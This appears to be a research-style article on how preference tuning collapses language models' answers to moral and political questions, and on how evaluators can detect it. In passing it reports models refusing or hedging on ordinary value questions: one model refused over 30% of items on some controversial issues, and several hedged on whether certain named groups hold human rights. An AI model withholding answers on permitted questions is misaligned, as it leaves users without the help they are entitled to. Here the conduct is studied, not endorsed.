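# When Preference-Tuned Language Models Look Consistent Because Their Answers Have Collapsed

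## How a model can look consistent without weighing the question

Developers tune chatbots on preferences. People or other AI models compare pairs of answers, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Researchers who study how such a model handles moral and political matters often start by checking its consistency. They ask one question in several wordings and count how often the answer stays the same. A high count can mean that the model responds to the substance of the question. It can also result from response collapse, in which the model's answers concentrate on one or a few responses across questions that call for different ones, so rewording a question would not change the answer.

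An evaluator asks two imagined models whether a man may break into his neighbour's house. The evaluator words the question in three ways, then adds a fact.

| Question | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| May a man break into his neighbour's house while the neighbour is away? | No | No |
| Is it all right for someone to force a neighbour's door when nobody is home? | No | No |
| A man's neighbour is on holiday. Is he entitled to break into the house? | No | No |
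| The neighbour is away, the house is on fire and a child is inside. May the man break in? | Yes | No |

Anyone who saw only the three rewordings would rate the models equally consistent. The question with the fire shows that Model A's "no" depended on the absence of an emergency, while Model B may have answered "no" without relying on anything in the question.

### Tuned models, variants and relevant facts

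Developers first train a base model to predict the next word across a very large body of text, and later apply preference tuning. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, describe the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in three stages. Developers fine-tune the base model on demonstrations of good answers, train a separate reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and then train the language model further to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same objective but fits the language model to people's comparisons directly, without a reward model. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) point out in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that either method can turn a slight preference among the raters into a strong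 one in the model.

A value question is one whose answer expresses a moral, political or other evaluative judgment. A variant changes the question's wording, option order or framing, which should not change the judgment. A model shows invariance if its judgment stays the same across variants, and content sensitivity if its judgment changes when a morally relevant fact changes. In the table, the rewordings test invariance and the fire tests content sensitivity.

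Deciding which changes are relevant takes some moral judgment. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, describe a law-abiding citizen who would not smuggle an illegal medicine for a stranger but might do so for their own child. The law and the illness are the same in both cases. Some people will count the family tie as a reason, others as a bias, and a model that ignores it is not obviously wrong. Evaluators do better with changes whose relevance or irrelevance few people would dispute, and they can check whether experts agree. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, added stray details to moral vignettes and had two experts confirm on a sample that the additions did not change the dilemmas.

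### Why evaluators test rewordings

Value questions have no answer key. To grade a moral verdict, an evaluator needs either a panel of people, which is expensive, or a second model as judge, whose own moral judgment is then in doubt. Testing for invariance avoids both problems because the evaluator compares two answers from the same model and doesn't have to decide which is right.

Failures on this test are informative. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers to moral dilemmas changed when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)". Earlier work had used such answers to draw conclusions about how closely models agree with people. Oh and Demberg rejected those conclusions, reasonably, because a preference that depends on the label probably doesn't reflect a value.

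Instability of this kind is common. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 12.4% of verdicts flipped when four models judged 2,939 scenarios under 11 kinds of rewriting. Retelling a story from another point of view flipped 17.2% of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 22.8% of Claude 3.7's, against noise floors of 3.9% and 6.2%. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) placed nine frontier models in simulated jobs, such as monitoring a chemical plant for leaks, and found that paraphrasing the scenario alone could change the rate of a given decision by up to 99 percentage points.

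Models look more consistent on simpler tests. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five frontier model families each gave the same yes-or-no verdict on at least nine of ten paraphrase pairs, both with and without extended reasoning. With only ten pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 20 points either way. Still, when every model scores near the top, the test can't be used to distinguish a model that considers each question carefully from one that repeats the same answer.

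A model that changes its answer when a question is reworded has failed to track the question's content, at least in that case, but a model that keeps its answer may have either tracked the content or ignored it. Libert and colleagues' definition of a coherent policy requires it to be invariant while the morally relevant features stay the same and sensitive when they change. Kilov and colleagues' benchmark measures only invariance, and they acknowledge that a model producing generic, template-like content would score as perfectly invariant despite having no moral sensitivity.

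### The model that labelled every pair "equivalent"

Something very similar had already happened in a setting with no moral questions or preference tuning. In *Accurate, yet inconsistent?*, Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz (2021) fine-tuned several language models of the time to classify pairs of sentences, with a tag on each sentence saying which one it was. They then either swapped the order of the tagged sentences or replaced the colon after the tag with brackets, neither of which changed the input's meaning. They measured consistency as the share of inputs for which a model's prediction stayed the same after the change.

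One of the tasks was MRPC, the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus, in which a model labels two sentences as equivalent or not equivalent. ELECTRA-small, a compact model, labelled every pair "equivalent" regardless of the input, so it scored 100% on both consistency tests. On the swapped-order test, it outscored both RoBERTa-base, a better model, at 94.9% and the human annotators at 91.9%.

ELECTRA-small's accuracy showed that it was giving the same answer every time. It was right on 68.4% of the pairs, exactly the share that are equivalent, so a model that always answered "equivalent" would get the same score. RoBERTa-base reached 87.0%. BART-base got 70.8% of the pairs right and scored 99.8% on the swapped-order test, so it was probably answering "equivalent" almost every time too. Jang and colleagues sensibly concluded that high consistency should not be trusted when accuracy is very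 low.

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, deliberately built a constant responder like the one ELECTRA-small became by accident. Their benchmark tests each fact, such as the network on which a television programme first aired, with several phrasings of the same question. The constant responder, used as a baseline, always gives the most common answer for that type of fact. It was 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate. BERT-large, the most consistent real model, was 61.1% consistent and 48.1% accurate. Elazar and colleagues measured consistency and correctness separately, so readers can see that the baseline's perfect consistency does not reflect knowledge.

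Value questions usually have no accuracy figure to check the consistency figure against, so a model that always gives the same answer looks like one with firm convictions.

Adding more structural tests helps less than one might expect. Libert and colleagues score agents on four properties, and an imagined agent that always declines to act and waits for a human would satisfy three of them. Its verdict is stable under paraphrase. It satisfies monotonicity, the requirement that a verdict not swing back and forth as the stakes rise, because its verdict never changes. It also counts as decisive, because their scheme treats consistent deferral as a decision, which is reasonable since waiting can be the right response to uncertainty. The agent fails the fourth property, Pareto viability, which requires that an agent not pick an option when everyone involved prefers another and the relevant authorities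 permit it. This test catches the agent because it changes the facts of the case. Once the manager at the chemical plant has authorised the agent to stop the leak, waiting is wrong.

### One prompt, one question, many questions

"The model always says the same thing" can describe three different findings.

Answer concentration means that a model gives nearly the same answer each time it receives the same prompt. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), 19 model configurations answered each question about healthcare decisions ten times per condition, on five-point or seven-point scales. The median share of answers that fell on a model's most frequent answer ranged from 63% to 84%, depending on the question, compared with 20% or 14% by chance. Concentration is not a fault in itself. A model that condemned gratuitous cruelty in only eight of ten samples would be worse than one that condemned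 it in all ten. Dhingra (2026) argues in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* that whether variation in a model's output is good or bad depends on the task, since people want variety from a brainstorming partner and convergence from a source of medical facts. On a question that divides the public, ten identical verdicts may misrepresent public opinion, but they do not show that the model disregarded the question.

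The evaluator may instead have asked several variants of one question and received the same judgment each time. A good judge should have this property, called invariance.

Detecting response collapse requires comparing answers across different questions. Kirk and colleagues distinguished two kinds of diversity in generated text, using 16 outputs sampled for each of 500 inputs. Per-input diversity is the variety within each set of 16, averaged over the inputs. Across-input diversity is the variety in a pool that holds one output from each input. RLHF cut per-input diversity substantially compared with fine-tuning on demonstrations alone. On some measures it also cut across-input diversity, which suggests that the tuned models wrote more similar text whatever the input was. Collapse on value questions still needs separate evidence, because the tasks were summarising and following instructions,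 and similar prose can express opposite verdicts.

That evidence depends on the choice of questions. If every question on a test is about whether a plainly wrong act is permissible, a model should answer "no" every time, so uniform answers can't show whether it weighed each question. The test has to include questions whose sound answers differ.

Disputes between two people supply such questions, because either party can tell the story. If the model holds that one of them was at fault, its verdict on the narrator should reverse when the other party narrates. A model that sides with the narrator both times is giving the same answer to two questions that call for opposite ones. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, used a test of this sort on a small Gemma model that they had trained to argue moral dilemmas, with the model itself judging which arguments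 were better. Training made the model much more consistent by the usual standard, as reversing the order of the options flipped its verdict on 6.6% of ambiguous dilemmas, down from 14.3%. Yet its rate of siding with the narrator from both perspectives barely moved, from 45.3% to 44.0%, and its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. The model had not collapsed in every respect, since it recognised ambiguity slightly more often than before.

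A model that answers consistently can still be responding to the details of the question. Sauter and Schirmer tested 22 models on dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, asking each in three equivalent question forms and both option orders, ten times each. In the basic versions, 19 of the 22 leaned towards keeping the rule, which on its own could look like a default answer. Then they changed the context, for instance by spelling out the harm that breaking the rule would prevent or by making the person at risk a family member. Nearly all the models shifted towards breaking the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points, and the strict ones shifted about as much as the undecided ones. In a small survey, people shifted by roughly 8 to 12 points. Shifts of that size often don't change the final verdict, so counting only changed verdicts would miss some of the sensitivity to context.

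### What an audit has to find out

Collapsed answers are usually hedged, default or majority answers. A hedged answer sets out several sides and commits to none. A default answer is one the model gives regardless of the question's content, such as "no", the midpoint of a rating scale or a refusal. A majority answer is the one most raters or respondents prefer, given with far more certainty than their share warrants, as when 60% of people favour a policy and the model endorses it every time.

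All three stay the same when the question is reworded, and each can be the right answer to a particular question, so an evaluator cannot tell from the answer alone whether the model weighed the question. Researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities made a related point in *Nature* in 2026. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham's summary of their paper, current tests do not prove moral competence, and better ones would show how and why a model responds to a moral scenario as it does.

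To audit apparent consistency, an evaluator needs to find out what would have changed the model's verdict. Model A changed its verdict when the evaluator added a fire with a child inside. That fact had no effect on Model B, but it is the only one the evaluator has tried. Model B's answers might reflect a very strict view of property, under which even a fire does not excuse entering someone else's house. That view would still allow a man to enter his own house, so if Model B also answers "no" when asked whether he may, the view cannot explain its answers.

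## How preference tuning concentrates a model's answers

Suppose 80% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. A model that matched its raters would give A about 80% of the time. Under common settings, a model that fully optimized the preference-tuning objective would give A 99.9999% of the time. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive that figure from the objective.

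### From a split vote to near-certainty

The derivation starts with the reward model, which gives each answer a score, r. Developers fit the scores so that the gap between two answers predicts how raters will choose between them. They usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the share of raters who prefer A is

p = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

An 80:20 split gives a gap of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, and an even split gives no gap. The reason for the split doesn't affect the gap. It is the same whether four-fifths of raters always pick A and the rest always pick B, or every rater picks A 80% of the time.

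Developers then train the language model to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the model's distribution over answers and π₀ is the reference policy, usually the model as it stood just before preference tuning. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π₀, and β sets how much that movement costs. If β were zero, the best strategy would be to give the highest-scoring answer every time, however narrow its lead. With β above zero, the best distribution is

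π(A) ∝ π₀(A) × exp(r(A)/β)

DPO has the same optimum. Since exp(r(A)/β) is exp(r(A)) raised to the power 1/β, and exp(r(A)) is proportional to p, Slocum and colleagues can replace the score with the raters' share:

π(A) ∝ π₀(A) × p^(1/β)

π(B) ∝ π₀(B) × (1 − p)^(1/β)

β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the raters' shares to a power between 10 and 100. With the 80:20 split, β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives both answers the same probability, the odds on A are 4 to the 10th power, or just over a million to one. B would be as likely as A only if the reference policy favoured B by the same margin.

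The result extends to longer lists of answers if p is the share of raters who like an answer best and a generalised Bradley-Terry model fits their choices. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage and the other three options get 20%, 15% and 10%. With a flat reference policy and β = 0.1, the formula gives the minimum wage about 99.996% of the tuned model's answers. This is a majority answer in the sense defined earlier, and it can arise without anyone designing it.

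These percentages describe what the objective rewards, and real training may stop well short of that optimum. A shift in the same direction has also appeared in practice. When Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with DPO at β = 0.1, its confidence on two multiple-choice benchmarks matched its accuracy less well than before. Those benchmarks have right answers, so the experiment doesn't show how much training sharpened the model's split over values.

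Sharpening can also be useful, because following the majority filters out raters' mistakes. In HH-RLHF, the preference dataset from the chat experiments, raters disagree 37% of the time, and much of that disagreement is probably noise. But the objective applies the same correction to a political minority as to a rater who misread the question.

### What sharpening does to a framing effect

Sharpening also changes how a framing effect appears in a model's answers. The example below uses invented numbers and a flat reference policy. It assumes that a change in wording slightly shifts raters' preferences and that the reward model learns this shift accurately.

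| Raters who prefer the answer, first wording → second | Tuned model at β = 0.1 | Tuned model at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% → 70% | 99.9999% → 99.98% | above 99.9999% in both |
| 52% → 48% | 69% → 31% | 99.97% → 0.03% |

On the lopsided question, the wording changed the minds of a tenth of the raters, but the tuned model's answers hardly change. At β = 0.1, the second wording lowers the odds of the more common answer from a million to one to below five thousand to one, yet an evaluator who sampled 100 answers to it would have only about a 2% chance of seeing even one that differed.

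On the close question, a much smaller shift among raters reverses the model's usual answer. At β = 0.01, the model almost always gives one answer under one wording and the opposite answer under the other, as if it held two opposite convictions.

Framing effects are visible only over a narrow range of rater splits. With a flat reference policy and β = 0.1, the tuned probability stays between 1% and 99% only if the raters' split is closer than about 61:39. At β = 0.01, the limit is about 51:49. A model will therefore tend to look stable in a consistency test if raters mostly agree on the questions, but the same model may look erratic if the questions are close.

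A reference policy rarely gives every answer equal probability, and this matters when raters are almost evenly split. At β = 0.1, a 52:48 split multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by only 2.2. If the reference policy gave the other answer 70% of the time, the tuned model would still give that answer slightly more often, even though most raters preferred the alternative.

### Whether the KL penalty is to blame

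Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the KL penalty, even though the penalty is the part of the objective that keeps the model near its starting point. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It proves that if the reference policy gives every answer some probability, the optimal policy does too, and infers that the model "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution". The proof is sound, but the inference gives little practical assurance. In the 80:20 example, answer B keeps a probability of 0.0001%, which is above zero but too small for any ordinary evaluation to detect.

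*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) gives a more useful account of mode collapse, the usual name for a model's concentration on one or a few outputs. It shows that variety depends more on the size of β, and on how the gaps between rewards compare with the gaps between reference probabilities, than on the order of the KL divergence's two arguments. Because the divergence is asymmetric, many researchers believed that swapping the arguments would preserve variety, but the swap doesn't reliably help. Under common settings, both versions of the penalty tend to define an optimum with most of its probability in one place, so a better training algorithm would only bring the model closer to that optimum.

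GX-Chen and colleagues base their explanation on the exponential in the formula, which turns a fixed difference in reward into a fixed ratio of probabilities. That ratio grows exponentially as β shrinks. If two answers have exactly the same reward, training keeps their ratio the same as in the reference policy. A good answer that was rare before tuning therefore stays rare compared with an equally good common one, whatever the value of β.

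Developers could keep more variety by raising β, the weight on the KL penalty, but this also ties the model more tightly to the reference policy, including the habits they were trying to train out. Soft Preference Learning, the remedy Slocum and colleagues propose, controls the two effects separately.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) argue in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* that the pressure towards collapse comes from maximising average reward itself. A model samples its common answers more often, so those answers receive larger updates, which make them more common still. In their analysis, this feedback can make one answer more likely than another even when both earn the same reward, and a KL penalty only works against it. Their claim concerns how the model changes during training, while GX-Chen and colleagues describe where training ends up,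 so both can be true.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) considers tasks in which an automatic checker marks each answer right or wrong, so all the right answers tie. As β approaches zero, the ideal optimum drops the wrong answers but keeps the base model's spread over the right ones, so it does not collapse. But a real network may be unable to represent that distribution. Dymetman compares two imperfect candidates in a toy example with three valid outputs. One is right 93% of the time and close to the ideal spread, while the other is right 98% of the time but puts most of its probability on a single output. At a low enough β, the second scores higher on the objective. In preference tuning on value questions, raters seldom leave the answers exactly tied, so the p^(1/β) result applies more directly.

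### Raters prefer familiar text

The derivation so far takes the raters' preferences as given. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the preferences themselves are a second cause of concentration. It proposes that raters systematically favour text that feels familiar, a tendency it calls typicality bias. The idea draws on findings in psychology that people tend to like what they have met before and to judge statements that are easy to process as more truthful.

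*Verbalized Sampling* models the reward as the answer's real usefulness plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model. Since a base model predicts text, the probability it gives an answer is a rough measure of how conventional that answer is. To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for an answer's correctness and its overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and found that raters tended to rate the more conventional answer as more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 using one base model's probabilities and 0.65 ± 0.07 using another's.

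Putting this reward into the KL-regularised objective gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true usefulness/β)

where y is any answer and the reference policy is the base model. Any α above zero sharpens the base model's own leanings. If α were 0.5 and β were 0.1, the exponent on π₀ would be 6, and a 60:40 lean in the base model between two equally useful answers would become 92:8. Without the bias it would stay at 60:40. (The measured values of α don't belong in this calculation as they stand, because Zhang and colleagues fitted them to the average probability per token, a token being a word or part of one, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.)

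Typicality bias could therefore concentrate a model's answers even on questions where raters consider the possible answers equally good on their merits. On a moral question, the familiar text might be a stock paragraph about competing considerations. The HelpSteer result doesn't establish this for moral questions, since it concerns assistant answers in general. Some of the measured bias could also be good judgment about writing, because one of two equally correct answers may be clearer, and clear prose may be both more probable under a base model and more helpful.

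### Where in training the variety goes

Both explanations start from a reference policy, which may already have lost much of its variety during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the earlier stage in which the model learns from demonstrations. Researchers disagree about whether SFT or preference tuning reduces variety more.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) traced the loss of diversity through 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, whose developers released the intermediate versions. Two of the lineages, Think and Instruct, go through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, but they use different data. Think's SFT stage uses about 2.3 million worked-out chains of reasoning from two teacher models. Instruct starts from the finished Think-SFT model and trains on about 2.2 million examples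 from a wider range of sources, without the chains of reasoning.

Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and used numerical representations of the text to measure how much the answers differed in meaning. The drops in diversity they found at each training stage imply the following levels, as a share of the base model's diversity.

| Diversity remaining | Think | Instruct |
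|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 38% | 62% |
| After DPO | 34% | 39% |
| After reinforcement learning | 38% | 34% |

Think collapses at SFT, leaving little diversity for DPO to remove. Instruct started from a model with 38% of the base model's diversity. Its broader SFT data raised that to 62%, and DPO then removed 23 points, most of the gain. Given this history, it makes sense that Karouzos and colleagues describe Instruct as collapsing at DPO, even though it was already 38 points below the base model after SFT. A third lineage, RL-Zero, applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model and keeps 93% of its diversity on average, so reinforcement learning alone did not produce the narrowing.

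Losing some variety is an improvement, because some of the variety in base models' answers comes from mistakes. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the drop in variety came from removing wrong answers and how much came from narrowing among correct ones. On a test of instruction-following, about 83% of the drop remained when they looked only at correct answers, compared with 38% on a set of programming problems. Researchers can't separate the two effects for value questions, which have no agreed correct answers.

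In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) attributes this concentration to DPO. Liu sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of factual questions that invite common misconceptions, and for each question grouped the answers with similar spelling. The single-cluster rate is the share of questions for which all ten answers fell into one group. For Qwen3-14B, it was 1.0% in the base model and 28.5% in the tuned model. The rate was much lower in other tuned models, at 5.5% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 1.0% for Mistral-7B.

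Qwen's developers did not publish a separate SFT checkpoint, so Liu used two other model families to look for which training stage was responsible. In the Zephyr family, the rate rose from 0% in the base model to 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO. In Tulu-3, it was 0% in the base model and after SFT, then 0.5% after DPO and further reinforcement learning.

These figures are weak evidence that DPO causes the collapse. Zephyr's rise from 1.5% to 4.0% on 200 questions is a change from three questions to eight. Liu also reports the average number of distinct groups among the ten answers, which uses all the data. For Zephyr, this average fell about as much at SFT (from 9.28 to 8.63) as at DPO (to 8.01). For Tulu-3, it fell at SFT and partly recovered afterwards. Another of Liu's conclusions, that the severity depends on the training recipe, is better supported and agrees with what Karouzos and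 colleagues found by varying the data. It also helps explain why earlier studies disagree. Karouzos and colleagues cite work that attributes the collapse to DPO in storytelling, to the reward step in creative tasks and to SFT in reasoning, and all of these findings could be right for the models examined.

Qwen's rate of 28.5% also depends heavily on the method. Liu cut answers off at 40 tokens, and short answers have less room to differ. On 50 of the questions, the rate fell from 32% to 8% when the limit rose to 200 tokens, although Liu also reports a rate of 33.5% at 200 tokens on a set of 200 questions. Grouping answers by whether a model judges that they imply each other gives a rate of only 6% to 9% on the 200 questions. On the full benchmark of 790 questions, the rate was 40% when answers were grouped by spelling and 79% when they were grouped by a looser measure of meaning. A single-cluster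 rate therefore means very little without the length limit and the grouping rule.

### Models that vary too much

Fine-tuning does not always concentrate a model's answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compared models with the people they were supposed to imitate, using the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent answers to the same question match. In the income-inequality survey above, two random respondents would agree 37.5% of the time. A model that always chose the minimum wage would have a collision probability of 100%, so its collision ratio, the model's probability divided by the human one, would be about 2.7. A ratio of 1 means that the model's answers vary as much as people's do, and a ratio below 1 means that they vary more.

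Skobelev and colleagues tested four small instruction-tuned models on three large opinion surveys, asking each model to answer as a member of a given demographic group. Three of the models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, and the fourth was close to 1. The same models then wrote programs for a set of coding problems, and the researchers compared the structure of these programs with that of human solutions. Both Qwen models' programs were more varied than the human solutions, and both Gemma models' programs were less varied. One of the Qwen models had been too uniform on the surveys, so the same model can be too uniform on one task and too varied on another.

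Further supervised fine-tuning on human answers moved the models towards the human level, whether they started above or below it. After roughly 3,000 survey examples, every model's median ratio was within 10% of 1 on every survey. Training on fewer examples could move the ratio further from 1. On one survey, the ratio for the model that had started closest to 1 rose to 2.22 before falling back.

This is good evidence that fine-tuning does not have to make a model's answers uniform. It is consistent with the p^(1/β) result, because these models learned to reproduce a distribution of answers rather than maximise a reward. Imitation comes closer to the human spread as data is added. More preference data would only make the estimate of p more accurate, and the objective would still raise p to the same power.

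### Why a concentrated answer is not yet a collapsed one

All three studies compare answers to the same prompt, so they measure answer concentration, not response collapse. The formula allows concentration without collapse because p is specific to each question. Suppose 95% of raters prefer "no" when asked whether a man may break into his absent neighbour's house, and 90% prefer "yes" when the house is on fire with a child inside. At β = 0.1 with a flat reference policy, the optimal policy is almost certain to answer "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second. This model is far more certain than its raters, but its preferred answer still changes when there is a fire, as theirs does.

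A model can repeat an answer without having lost the alternatives. In an example from *Verbalized Sampling*, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee tells the same joke each time. When asked once for five jokes with their probabilities, it produces five different ones. Across creative-writing tasks, requests of this kind recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. Karouzos and colleagues are more pessimistic about recovering variety after training, but they base this view on switching off the Think models' written reasoning, which doesn't change the request.

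Answers with similar wording can also reach different verdicts. Karouzos and colleagues used the PRISM dataset to test whether training imposes one perspective on contested topics. On PRISM, the Think model's answers were 78% less diverse in meaning than the base model's, yet a separate model that detects contradictions still found many among them. The final Instruct model's answers contradicted one another less. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the contradictions in Think's answers reflected several views or incoherence.

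Concentration becomes response collapse only if the same answer is favored on question after question. Sharpening can easily cause this if raters even mildly prefer one kind of answer regardless of topic. Suppose that on each of a hundred moral questions, 60% of raters prefer a hedged answer to one that takes a side. With a flat reference policy and β = 0.1, the optimal model hedges about 98% of the time on every question, including those where the raters who wanted a verdict would have agreed on one.

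## Identifying hedges, refusals, default answers and majority answers

A model that hedges on 98% of moral questions may appear steady or neutral in a consistency test, or be absent from the data, depending on how the evaluator codes its answers. Coding means classifying each answer by type before computing any score. Five codes cover most answers to a value question.

| Code | What the model did | Example: "Should the town ban cars from its centre?" |
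|---|---|---|
| Committed verdict, with direction | Took a side, with or without caveats | "Yes, though shopkeepers will need help at first." |
| Hedge | Discussed the question and took no side | "Supporters point to cleaner air, opponents to lost trade." |
| Midpoint | Chose the middle of a scale | "3 out of 5" |
| Refusal | Declined to answer | "I don't give opinions on local politics." |
| Unparseable | Left a blank, broke off, wandered off topic or contradicted itself | An essay that stops before its conclusion |

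The direction of an answer needs two entries, one for whether the model agreed with the statement as written and one for which side of the dispute its answer favours. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) gave nine models the booklets that Swiss citizens receive before federal referenda and asked them to vote. Two of the models voted "Nein" on 83–94% of the proposals, whatever the proposals' political direction. Such a model scores near the centre of a left-right scale because its rejections of left-wing and right-wing proposals cancel out. Counting the "no" votes reveals this pattern but not its cause, since a voter who distrusts change might also reject most proposals.

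### How coding changes a score

Suppose an evaluator puts 100 questions to a model in two wordings each and gets the following pairs of answers. The numbers are invented.

| Answers to the two wordings | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The same verdict twice | 30 |
| Opposite verdicts | 10 |
| A verdict and a refusal | 20 |
| A hedge both times | 25 |
| A hedge and a midpoint | 15 |

When the evaluator keeps all five codes separate, the two answers match in 55 of the 100 pairs. If the evaluator drops every pair that contains a refusal, they match in 55 of 80, or 69%. If the evaluator keeps the refusals but codes both hedges and midpoints as "neutral", they match in 70 of the 100. If the evaluator does both, they match in 70 of 80, or 87.5%, but in 40 of those 70 pairs neither answer takes a side.

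Dropping refusals is especially misleading here because in all 20 of those pairs the model gave a verdict under one wording and withheld it under the other. Deleting these pairs removes evidence that rewording changed the model's behaviour. An evaluator interested only in whether verdicts are stable can fairly report that they matched in 30 of 40 pairs, provided the evaluator also states that the other 60 pairs didn't contain two verdicts.

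*Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" instead of picking one of two options. When asked directly for their preferences, the models gave one of these neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. The study then excluded these answers because ties would have spoiled its rankings of each model's preferences. That is defensible, but it means that a model that was neutral most of the time is ranked on the few comparisons left. Merging the two neutral answers also hides a difference. "Depends" implies that more facts would settle the matter, while "equal preference" implies that the facts are sufficient and neither option is better. Qwen-3-8B mostly chose "depends", while Gemma-3-4B chose "equal preference" in about 70% of cases.

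Refusals can also cluster, which makes an overall refusal rate misleading. In *MillStone* (2025), a benchmark of controversial issues, one model refused more than 30% of the time on 19 issues, about a sixth of the total, while the other models rarely refused.

### When a caveat becomes a hedge

The hardest distinction is between a verdict with caveats and a hedge. In *Hedging and Non-Affirmation*, Javed, Yanni and colleagues (2026) asked seven models whether particular groups should have certain human rights, such as the right to own property or to seek asylum. They drew 23 questions from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and asked each one about 205 national and stateless identities.

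Javed and colleagues coded separately whether an answer affirmed the right and whether it hedged by bringing in an opposing view. An answer counted as hedging if it gave the opposing view equal weight, mentioned it but played it down, or only alluded to it. An answer did not count as hedging if it raised the opposing view only to refute it, or if it described how well a country protects the right in practice. Two language models coded the answers, and an answer received either label only if both models agreed.

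On this definition, Gemini 2.5 Pro hedged at least once for 28.6% of the identities. It gave at least one answer that didn't affirm a right for only 2.4% of them, so most of its hedged answers said yes and also mentioned the other side. An evaluator who reserves "hedge" for answers that commit to neither side would find hedging for at most 2.4% of the identities. Keyword searches can mislead even more. GPT-4.1 Mini left out the word "yes" at least once for 82.5% of the identities, but the coders, who read for meaning, found a non-affirming answer for only 11.1%.

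Hedging also varied with the group. One model plainly affirmed a persecuted minority's right to return to its country, but gave arguments for and against when the question named a different people. Javed and colleagues found a statistically significant link between identity and hedging in four of the seven models. The evidence is very strong for Gemini 2.5 Pro but weak for the other three, with p-values between 0.015 and 0.036 before correction for testing seven models. Claude Sonnet 4 hedged on only about five identities.

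Hedging also varied with the right in question. No model hedged on slavery or torture, and models hedged most on the right to take part in elections. Adding "Given their history" to the questions increased hedging in every model.

An evaluator who sees a model hedge on one sensitive topic shouldn't assume that it hedges on everything. But hedging on some questions and not others isn't enough to show good judgment. The Universal Declaration grants these rights to everyone, so the answer shouldn't depend on which group is named.

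### Balanced lists after tuning

On American politics, one tuned model came much closer to hedging uniformly. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave 84 unfinished sentences to Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training, which combined supervised fine-tuning with DPO. The sentences covered politics, history, science and everyday matters. The base model wrote that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege" and that Medicare for All would be "a disaster". The tuned model called abortion access "a complex and sensitive topic", listed arguments on each side, and described Medicare for All neutrally.

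Earlier work had found a direction in the tuned model's activations that separates tweets by Republican members of Congress from tweets by Democrats. Tam scored each of the 84 sentences along this direction. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.235 in the base model and 0.07 in the tuned one. The tuned model's activations still contained partisan structure, although its ordinary answers no longer showed it.

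The drop in spread is hard to interpret. It comes from a single small model, and the direction was fitted to the tuned version, so the base model's scores along it may not measure partisanship at all, as Tam acknowledges. The texts are better evidence of a change, but they aren't all hedges. When asked to complete "The Heritage Foundation promotes...", the base model wrote in the think tank's voice and the tuned model listed the think tank's positions, which is a good answer to that prompt.

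The tuned answers do share a style. Tam included a sentence about the best way to cook a steak as a non-political control, and even there the tuned model replied that it was "a matter of personal preference" and gave a numbered list of methods. On the other 83 prompts, the internal feature that added most to the tuned model's score tracked a formal, itemised style rather than any particular policy. An evaluator who codes only style would find the answers almost completely uniform, though some of that uniformity is harmless.

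A balanced list of views may also contain more than the yes-or-no answers it replaces. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2025) compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with its chat version on 434 short, controversial questions. Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4 coded each answer as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". The base model mostly answered yes or no. The chat model mostly gave "both", and its five answers to a question agreed with one another far more often.

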